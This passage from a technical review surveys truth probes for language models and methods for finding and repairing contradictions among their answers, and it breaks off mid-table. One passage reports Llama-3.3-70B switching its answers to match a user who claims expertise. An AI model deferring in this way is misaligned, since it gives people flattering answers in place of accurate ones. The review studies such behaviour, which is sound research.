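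The feature a probe detects may not be truth. A probe trained on sentences about cities might detect only that "Paris" and "France" often appear together. If it also worked on chemical elements, that would rule out a feature specific to cities, but the probe could still be detecting which words usually go together. Negation is a stricter test, because "Paris is not in France" contains the same associated words and is false. Conjunctions test whether the probe's output depends on both parts of a sentence.

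### Failures on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that probes trained on several topics could classify statements about a new topic as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using three of its last nine layers. Accuracy on new topics ranged from 69% to 97%. They then tested the probes on negated statements, about half of which were true. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

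| Test | Science facts (%) | Companies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements, new topic | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated statements, no negations added to training | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated statements, after training on their originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60 | 57–63 |

If the word "not" had no effect on a probe's output, the probe would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original. Such a probe with 81% accuracy on science facts would have 19% accuracy on their negations. The real probes did better than that, so negation had some effect on their outputs, but too little to reverse them reliably.

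Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. But the language model might also contain a general truth signal that this training failed to isolate. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument about failed transfer in general in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They found that a probe trained on many kinds of statement together could do well on all of them, even where probes trained on one kind failed on another.

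### Contrast-Consistent Search

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It starts with pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It then looks for a probe that minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

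loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that meets this condition by assigning 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
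| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation are coherent, but the probe's training loss is much lower for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even when the language model is unsure, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probe's outputs cannot be read as the model's degrees of belief.

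The second row of the table swaps true and false from the first row and has a lower loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe this as an unmotivated downward bias and use a symmetrical version of the loss. Neither version determines which end of the direction means "true". Researchers choose the end that makes the probe right more often on labelled examples, so its accuracy on those examples cannot fall below 50%.

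According to Levinstein and Herrmann, Burns and colleagues often reported probe accuracy above 80%, slightly better on average than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model Burns and colleagues tested of the left-to-right type that most chatbots use.

Farquhar and colleagues object that many features unrelated to truth give an equally low loss. For example, a probe could track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that any CCS probe can be converted into one that sorts the questions arbitrarily, with no change in the symmetrical loss. These proofs do not show that training would find such a probe, and a linear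 probe may be unable to compute the number of letters.

Their experiments show the problem also occurs in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS probes could no longer distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and many instead identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

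The consistency requirement may also have contributed little to the original success of CCS. Principal component analysis only finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, yet Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that it was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Both methods first remove the average difference between the "yes" and "no" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent difference left after this step may not represent knowledge.

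When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on plain statements and their negations, the loss was as low as 0.003, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In one layer, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, although only about half of the affirmative statements were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Its outputs were almost perfectly consistent only because training minimizes a loss that penalizes inconsistency, so a CCS probe's consistency is not evidence that the language model is consistent.

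### Negation in different layers

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported a more favourable result using simple, uncontroversial, labelled statements. According to the summary in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), several types of probe transferred well between the paper's datasets, and mass-mean probes did best. Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along the truth directions, and the mass-mean direction caused the largest increase in the probability that the model would call a false statement true.

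Later work by Bao and colleagues helps explain why some probes fail on negation and others do not. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would have passed.

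They also examined only one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,594 statements about which country a city is in. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements judged such statements almost perfectly, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they ranked false negated statements above true ones, as a probe that ignores "not" would. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements also worked on the negated ones.

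Poulis and colleagues measured two directions. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, while a second direction reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction explained more. Bao and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, close to this crossover, so some of the failures they attribute to limited capability may reflect the choice of layer.

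The choice of layer probably does not explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because they used the last layers of their model. Their LLaMA model was older, and their statements about science and companies were less uniform than sentences about cities. Either difference could have made negation harder for the probes.

### Conjunctions, counting and coherence

Probes trained on simple statements also work on some compound ones. Bao and colleagues found above-chance AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B for statements joined by "and" and by "or", although scores for "or" were notably lower on three topics. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single city facts also worked well on statements joining two such facts with "and".

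But a high AUROC on compound statements does not show that the readings are consistent. A probe that scored two-part statements by counting their true parts would have a perfect AUROC on "and" statements, where true ones score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1. It would also have a perfect AUROC on "or" statements, where true ones score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. Yet it would give the same score of 1 to the false statement "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" and the true statement "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain". A test of consistency has to compare readings for the same facts on one scale. For any claims A and B, "A and B" must be no more probable than A, and A must be no more probable than "A or B".

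Probes do much worse when the model has to count. One task in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two. A probe that works on stored facts may therefore fail on conclusions the model has to derive from them.

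Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether readings fit together. Their probe, from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), divides probability between "true", "false" and "neither". The last category covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They took readings for a statement P, another statement x and the conditional "Given x, P" in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the logic they use, a conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, so the conditional cannot be more likely to be true than P. If P gets 0.90 and "Given x, P" gets 0.93, the readings are incoherent.

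At most 0.21% of the statement pairs satisfied all the constraints exactly, but the violations were usually small. In the median model, the typical adjustment needed to make the readings coherent was 0.015 per probability for city locations, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for word definitions. Part of this near-coherence may come from the probe rather than the language model. Dies and colleagues trained the probe on conditionals whose labels followed the same logic, and a probe that reproduces those labels confidently will be nearly coherent.

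### Premises and irrelevant text

A probe's reading for a statement should change when the context is relevant to that statement. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions. One asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Its premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the prompt calls each premise "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B without any premises, then added them. The table compares the probe's average reading for an answer with the probability that the model gives to calling the answer "correct".

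| Text before the answer | Probe | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premises, called correct | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Supporting premises, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opposing premises, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Opposing premises, called correct | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Both changed in the right direction when the premises were called correct. Calling the premises incorrect weakened their effect without reversing it. This could be sensible, because the premises are true and the model may rely more on its own knowledge of them than on the prompt. Accepting whatever the prompt says would also be defensible, so a researcher has to decide which policy the model should follow before scoring these readings.

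Irrelevant text causes a clearer problem. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the probe's reading changed about as much, on average, as it did with the real premises. Unrelated sentences had nearly as large an effect, and the model's own response was similarly sensitive to irrelevant text. Training the probes with premises present roughly halved its relative effect in some cases but did not remove it.

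The conditionals in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* point to a similar weakness. For each statement P that the probe classes as a belief, the paper takes the probe's reading for "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the probe does not class as false. The stability of P is the share of these x that leave the reading above a threshold, which is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements classed as beliefs. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for city locations, so on average about 12% of the other statements pushed the reading below the threshold. Most of these statements were about other cities and should have made no difference.

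The format of the prompt can also affect how well a truth probe works. For simple city facts, Poulis and colleagues found that in some layers the truth direction for a bare statement was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statement after "Is the following correct?" Probes trained on bare statements also became much less accurate in some layers when the prompt included the question. But some probes still work well when the format changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain text still had an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B when the statements appeared in a chat format. Researchers therefore need to check a probe in the format they plan to use before treating a change in its reading as a change in the model's belief.

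### When the model's answers conflict

Poulis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others that documented three kinds of disagreement between probes and models' answers, and found that probes were often better calibrated when the answers were uncertain. A disagreement does not prove that the model holds the belief the probe indicates. Researchers train the probe to predict correct labels, so it may combine information in a way that the model does not.

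Ying and colleagues studied conflicting answers from Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then repeated each one with a message from a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with matched cases in which it kept its original one. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely distinguished the two, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A similar probe did better before chat training, scoring 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

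The internal signal may have changed along with the answer, so that the model came to represent the user's answer as true. However, a probe trained directly to distinguish switched answers from kept ones had an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations did differ between the two. That difference might reflect deference to the user rather than whether the model represents the answer as false.

Dies and colleagues found that internal readings weakly predicted how a model's answers would change. They paired beliefs with similar probe probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge the model's true-or-false answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, the probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable belief. The typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the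 expected direction in just 11 combinations. The result also doesn't show that the internal readings contradicted each other whenever the answers did.

None of these experiments directly tests whether contradictory answers to related factual questions come with contradictory probe readings. A tester could ask a model about a claim and its negation in separate conversations and take a probe reading for each. If the model answers "true" to both and the readings are 0.9 and 0.1, the contradiction probably arose after the probed layer. Readings of 0.9 and 0.8 would suggest an internal conflict, provided the probe handles negation correctly at that layer.

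The tester would also have to allow for the probe's own errors. If a probe is right about each statement 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one of three related statements about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Some of these misreadings will look like internal contradictions. The tester should therefore check whether the probe's readings conflict more often when the model's answers conflict than when the answers agree. To add anything, the probe would also have to explain conflicts left unexplained by the single number Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's replies.

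### Decoding a signal and using it

Even an accurate probe may read information that the model never uses in its answers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe can likewise transform a model's activations in whatever way best predicts the labels.

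Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth signal by changing the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Ying and colleagues found a general direction in Llama-3.3-70B that distinguished true from false statements with 85% to 100% accuracy across many kinds of statement. When they added a general direction of this kind to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratio of the probability of correct answers to that of wrong ones fell by about 7% on average. Adding directions specific to one kind of statement raised the ratio by about 5%.

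The model may still use the general direction despite the small negative effect. The researchers intervened in only one layer, and they suggest that the direction mixed factual truth with agreement with users. The topic-specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured, and had little effect where it initially preferred the wrong answer.

Marks and Tegmark showed that shifting a model's representations along a truth direction can change whether it labels a statement true or false. The shift might do this by making the word "true" more likely, without changing the model's inferences from the statement. A better test of consistency is whether the shift also affects related statements. Schouten and colleagues shifted the representations of premises towards "false" in seven layers of Llama-2-13B, then took probe readings for answers that depended on those premises. Readings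 for supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, while readings for contradicted answers rose. If the shift had simply carried over into later text, both would have fallen.

This is evidence that the direction plays some part in drawing inferences, but the researchers measured the effect with the same direction they shifted, and did not check whether the model's own answers changed to match. The premises were also in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that changing a stored fact would keep related answers consistent.

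## Finding contradictions among a model's answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, describe a conversation in which a question-answering model called oxygen colourless and then gave its colour as blue. It also said that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. Liquid oxygen is pale blue, so the first two answers may be compatible, but "green" contradicts the others. Someone writing a test about the colour of oxygen would probably not think to ask about plants. A tester can look for unexpected contradictions like this one in four steps:

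1. Generate claims related to the answer, from a database, from the model's other answers or by asking the model for reasons.
2. Put each claim to the model separately, and record its answer and its confidence.
3. Work out which claims imply or exclude one another. Each such link is a rule, and a rule can also be more or less certain.
4. Find the cheapest set of changes that removes the contradictions, where changing a confident answer costs more than changing an unsure one.

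### The cheapest repair

The fourth step is usually a problem in weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. Every belief and every rule has a weight. A program called a solver chooses which statements to treat as true so as to minimise:

cost = total weight of beliefs changed + total weight of rules broken

Suppose a model accepts "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9, "a swallow is a fish" with 0.6 and "a swallow has gills" with 0.7. The rules "birds are not fish" and "birds have no gills" each have a weight of 1.

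| Revision | Beliefs changed | Rules broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reject "fish" | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Reject "gills" | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Reject "fish" and "gills" | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Reject "bird" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The repair that rejects the least total weight removes the only true belief, because the two false ones together have more weight. The remaining answers are consistent, but they imply that the swallow is a fish.

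Now suppose the model also accepts "a swallow has feathers" with confidence 0.8, and a third rule with a weight of 1 says that feathered things are birds. Rejecting "bird" now means rejecting "feathers" as well, which raises the penalty to 1.7. The penalty for rejecting "fish" and "gills" is still 1.3, so the solver now keeps the true belief, "bird". The result of a repair can therefore depend on which related claims the tester included.

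The result also depends on how the tester turns confidence into a penalty for rejecting a belief. ConCoRD, Mitchell and colleagues' method, uses log-odds. The log-odds of the three original beliefs are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the penalty is 2.20 for rejecting "bird" and only 1.25 for rejecting the other two. The solver therefore gets the right answer even without the claim about feathers. Log-odds are justified here if the model's errors on the three claims are independent, because the probability that only "bird" is true is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108, compared with 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042 for the other repair.

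### Rules written by people

BeliefBank was an early system that used MaxSAT to repair a language model's answers. It stores the answers outside the model, so the solver can revise them without retraining the model. Kassner and colleagues tested it on the language model Macaw, with 12,525 yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants. They took most of their 2,612 rules from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, and removed false ones by hand. One rule is that every dog has a tail. Others make two categories, such as birds and fish, mutually exclusive.

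The questions came in ten batches, and the solver revised all the stored answers after each batch. BeliefBank also uses feedback, which adds three stored answers to the prompt before a new question. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt stated that a swallow is not a fish.

The table gives the results after the last batch. Consistency is the percentage of rules that the system's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose condition the system accepts. The F1 score combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts.

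| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Feedback and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The rise in consistency is unsurprising, because the solver enforces the same rules used to compute the consistency score. The gain in F1 is more impressive, but Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and used their rules to derive the labels of others. Enforcing the rules therefore moves the answers towards labels that partly came from those rules.

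Macaw also had a strong yes-bias. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted "a poodle is a bathroom". Rules that make categories mutually exclusive turn many of these yeses into noes. Requiring more confidence before accepting a yes might have produced some of the same gain, but the paper does not compare the two.

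The solver can also introduce errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer. Macaw also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules treated such traits as weak evidence of being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule against a rat being a cat.

### Rules from an inference classifier

Writing rules by hand is impractical for a model that can answer questions about almost anything. ConCoRD instead gets its rules from a separate natural language inference classifier. It takes one or more candidate answers to each question, turns them into statements and compares statements from different questions. In the example about capitals, the model's top answer is "Tbilisi" for both Georgia and Afghanistan. The classifier detects the contradiction, and the solver keeps "Tbilisi" for Georgia and changes the answer for Afghanistan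 to the model's second answer, "Kabul".

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on questions from BeliefBank's dataset. With the version of Macaw used in BeliefBank, F1 rose from 83.1 to 91.4 and consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. With a larger version, F1 rose from 85.5 to 93.1 and consistency from 87.1 to 94.7. The starting scores are much higher than BeliefBank's, so the two papers' final scores can't be compared directly.

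Surprisingly, the classifier's rules produced better answers than the hand-written ones, which raised F1 only to 86.2 and 90.5. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering rules for each pair of statements works better than following a fixed list. However, the comparison may understate how well the hand-written rules can work. The test measures consistency by how well answers obey the hand-written rules. The larger Macaw scored only 93.6 even when the solver used those rules, so the solver was not enforcing them strictly.

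A belief with many implications is easy to reject by mistake. Suppose "a swallow is a bird" implies ten statements, of which the model correctly accepts eight and wrongly rejects two. Keeping the belief breaks two rules, but rejecting it breaks none, because a rule about birds doesn't apply to things that aren't birds. The eight correct answers therefore don't count in the belief's favour. ConCoRD corrects for this by favouring solutions in which a belief and its implications are both true. Without the correction, F1 for the larger Macaw was 88.6 instead of 93.1.

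More than a quarter of ConCoRD's changes made answers worse, although accuracy still rose overall. With the larger Macaw, 723 changes improved answers and 277 (28%) made them worse. In a test on questions about pictures, 576 changes improved answers and 238 (29%) made them worse. The best classifier also differed from task to task, and Mitchell and colleagues could not identify what made one suitable.

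### Rules from the model itself

A third possibility is to let the model supply the rules. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which builds a belief graph, a network of statements that the model has labeled true or false, linked by rules. REFLEX starts from the possible answers to a multiple-choice question and prompts the model for reasons that would imply each one. It then prompts the model to check whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the answer. It repeats this for the reasons, up to five levels deep, and adds the negation of each statement. BeliefBank and ConCoRD link statements mostly in pairs, but a rule in REFLEX can have several premises, so REFLEX can represent contradictions like Macaw's about sparrows.

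In one example, the model answered that heating ice will not leave a puddle. It also answered that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two claims together imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. The smallest change that made the answers consistent was to reverse the first one, which was wrong.

REFLEX rescales a confidence c to e^(9(c − 1)) before using it as a penalty. In the swallow example, the confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 would become 0.41, 0.03 and 0.07. One confident belief then outweighs several doubtful ones, so REFLEX keeps the belief that a swallow is a bird.

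The researchers tested REFLEX with Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to generate and check reasons of this kind. The table gives percentages before and after the repair on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
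| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. One would expect this if the model's errors support each other, because REFLEX adds no outside information that could expose them. For example, the model assigned high confidence to two false beliefs, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver then changed a correct answer about deltas to match them.

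Many of the contradictions were between a statement and its negation. When Kassner and colleagues removed the rules linking such pairs, consistency in a preliminary test fell from 96.1% to 90.4%. Removing the rules that link reasons to conclusions lowered it only to 93.8%.

### Comparing the three sources of rules

None of the three papers reports what share of its rules is false, so their error rates cannot be compared directly.

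| Source of rules | What it covers | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| People (BeliefBank) | Only links that someone has written down | No overall rate |
| Inference classifier (ConCoRD) | Any pair of statements | 28–29% of changes made answers worse |
| The model itself (REFLEX) | Any rule the model proposes, including rules with several premises | In 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule and 10% a false one |

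ConCoRD's figure includes harm from both false rules and the base model's confidence in wrong answers. REFLEX's figures cover only questions it got wrong, and leave out false rules that did no damage. To compare the sources fairly, researchers would have to use all three on the same statements and check a random sample of the rules by hand.

People, classifiers and language models make different mistakes. People tend to overlook exceptions. BeliefBank, for instance, treats neighbouring categories in a taxonomy as mutually exclusive, which is only roughly true. Classifiers can miss a link when the statement they receive is faulty. In one case, ConCoRD wrongly converted a question about a picture and its answer into a statement, and the classifier then missed the inferences that could have corrected "background" to "buildings". REFLEX's model confused "some" with "all". It inferred that spiders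 catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal. It also missed obvious rules. When asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, it chose a lung, without accounting for people having two.

One advantage of testing a model for contradictions using rules it accepts is that any contradiction found is between the model's own beliefs, although the false belief may be the rule itself. If the contradiction depends on a rule that the model rejects, it shows only that the model disagrees with whoever wrote the rule.

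### Putting dates and places in order

One rule is enough to check answers about order: if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* proposes two ways to repair inconsistent answers, one based on graphs and one on energy. The model answers a question about every pair of items in both directions, so 20 events require 20 × 19 = 380 answers. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, and any loop of arrows is a contradiction.

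The graph-based method ranks the events by the number of arrows pointing at them, then reverses any arrow that conflicts with the ranking. The energy-based method gives each event i a position x_i on a line, and each answer "i comes before j" a penalty:

E = max(0, 1 + x_i − x_j)

The penalty is zero only if j is at least one unit later than i. The method then shifts the positions step by step to reduce the total penalty.

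Suppose a model is asked about each pair of events in both directions. It puts A before B both times and B before C both times, but it puts A before C once and C before A once. One arrow then points at A, two at B and three at C, so the graph-based method ranks them A, B, C. This reverses the one answer that put C before A. With A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 2, the energy-based method gives that answer a penalty of 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 and the others none. The order C, A, B, with the same spacing, would have a total penalty of 8. Both methods therefore discard the same answer. Unlike MaxSAT, they work by majority and give a hesitant answer as much weight as a confident one.

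*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports that the two methods' inconsistency scores correlate at 0.982 across models and datasets. This shows that the scores measure nearly the same thing, but it doesn't show that the repaired answers are true. In a separate test, the researchers randomly reversed some of the true relations between US states. The energy-based method recovered a nearly correct order when few relations were wrong, and its error rate grew steadily as more were reversed.

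Real errors are not random, however. Many of the models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that made this mistake every time would put the states in a consistent but reversed order, with east and west swapped. Its answers would contain no loops, so neither method would change them.

The paper also tests family relationships. The prompt states ten relationships in an invented family of 11 people, and the model has to work out the rest. Those ten determine the whole tree, so the reported score is an ordinary error rate. It ranged from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for DeepSeek-V2 with 16 billion parameters. Some errors were also contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. The energy-based method needs positions on a line or a map, so it does not apply directly to relations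 such as "aunt".

### Returning the contradiction to the model

In the methods above, the solver or algorithm makes the final choice, but some methods from 2026 use a solver to locate the contradiction and then let the model revise its answers. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) gives a model a "case file" of facts and rules, for example about a schedule or who has access to what, followed by five to eight related questions. The model translates each answer into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether all the formulas can be true together.

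If the model's answers cannot all be true given the case file, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of answers that contradict each other given that file. If the case file said that birds are not fish, "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow is a fish" would form a core. The model receives the core and proposes a revision. The method first tries changing the latest answer and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails.

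Across four kinds of case file, the share of question sets with no contradictions rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on single questions changed little. The share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17% to 19%, so the models did not avoid contradictions by giving that answer more often.

The preference for changing the latest answer makes the result depend on the order of the questions. If the first answer is wrong, the model may have to give up a correct later answer to stay consistent with it. Mistakes in translating text into formulas can also create or hide contradictions. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) addresses this for problems stated in ordinary language. When the solver finds no solution, the method returns a minimal core, a contradictory set of formulas that becomes consistent if any one is removed. It then prompts the model to check its translation against the original text.

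A contradiction can also lie in the premises. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a model to test both a hypothesis and its negation. If the premises rule out both, the premises must contradict each other. In one problem, an untrained model assumed on its own that nothing could be more than one of a rabbit, a squirrel and a turtle, and reached a wrong conclusion. The trained model found that both the hypothesis and its negation were impossible, identified its own assumptions as a possible cause and got the answer right.

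All three methods start from premises in the prompt. Using them to test facts a model learned in training would require another source of rules, which would introduce errors.

### Cross-examination by a second model

A tester can also have a second model choose the questions. In Cohen, Hamri and colleagues' *LM vs LM* (2023), an examiner model cross-examines another model, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before deciding whether the claim is correct. The two models can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

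In the paper's main example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When questioned, it names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner rejects the original claim. But Hera and Hymenaeus were both associated with marriage, so the answers contradict each other only if the question has just one correct answer.

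Cohen and colleagues tested the method on factual questions from four datasets. On TriviaQA, with ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over repeated examinations, the examiner rejected 80.8% of the false claims. Of the claims it rejected, 84.5% were false. Asking the examinee whether it was sure caught only 17.9% of the false claims. ChatGPT answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, so about 228 of every 1,000 claims would be false. The examiner would reject about 184 of these and miss 44, and it would also reject about 34 true claims.

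These figures measure how well the examiner detects false claims, not contradictions. An examiner that has information about Hymenaeus could reject the claim about Hera whatever the examinee replied, and a consistent set of false answers could pass. The examinee is also given its original claim and earlier replies, so it may adjust its answers to fit them. Cross-examination is therefore better suited to finding possible contradictions than to measuring how often they occur. To get answers without that influence, a tester could ask the model the examiner's questions again in separate conversations.

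### The cost of checking many pairs

Running the solver usually takes much less time than building the belief graph. REFLEX's solver takes less than a millisecond per question, and ConCoRD's takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A typical REFLEX graph has about 600 statements, and each call to the model takes about two seconds, so one call per statement would take 20 minutes in sequence. Running the calls at each level of the graph in parallel would reduce this to about 10 seconds.

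Comparing every answer with every other soon takes a lot of computation. The 30,000-cell answer table for 200 countries contains about 450 million pairs, and a classifier that checked 1,000 pairs a second would need more than five days. Finding contradictions like the one about sparrows would require checking every group of three answers, of which there are about 4.5 trillion.

False alarms are a bigger problem than time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, which form 499,500 pairs, and 50 of these pairs are contradictory. A classifier that detects 90% of real contradictions and wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would report 45 real contradictions and about 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. Raising the confidence threshold, as ConCoRD does, removes some false alarms but also some real contradictions.

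A tester can avoid most of these comparisons by choosing pairs that are likely to be related. Comparing only answers about the same country reduces the 450 million pairs to about 2.2 million, which the same classifier could check in 37 minutes. This would miss the Tbilisi contradiction, which involves two countries, so the tester should also compare answers that name the same city. The tester can also start with answers that differ sharply from the predictions of a low-rank completion. Salla and colleagues avoid pairwise comparison by having the solver check each new answer against all the previous ones together. The number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the number of questions, but the facts and rules must already be in logical form.

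## Whether the model rejects the contradiction on reflection

A solver can find two answers that break a rule, but the model may not accept the rule, or may have understood the questions differently from the tester. The tester can check by showing the model both answers and asking whether both can be true. If the model answers no without being pressed to, it has rejected the contradiction on reflection. Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately, but none of the studies cited here combines them for facts that a model learned in training.

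### Showing a model its own answers

The model that named Belfast as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began also denied, when asked separately, that Belfast is in Waldo County. A reflection test of these two answers has four steps:

1. Ask each question several times in separate conversations, and keep the pair only if both answers are steady. An answer that varies between samples may be a guess.
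2. In a new conversation, show both questions with their answers and ask whether both answers can be true. The prompt should not suggest that anything is wrong.
3. If the model says no, ask which answer should go, and allow "both" and "I can't tell" as replies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in fresh conversations, where the model cannot see its earlier verdict.

The tester can also repeat each original question in a fresh conversation, but the answers will probably be the same as before. Reflection does not change the model's parameters, so the model will deny that Belfast is in Waldo County about as often as it did at the start. The test shows what the model concludes when both answers are in its context.

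The model can respond in four main ways, and the tester needs a further check to tell them apart.

| Outcome | Response to the Belfast answers | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the clash | Says that both can be true | It says the same when the answers appear in the opposite order |
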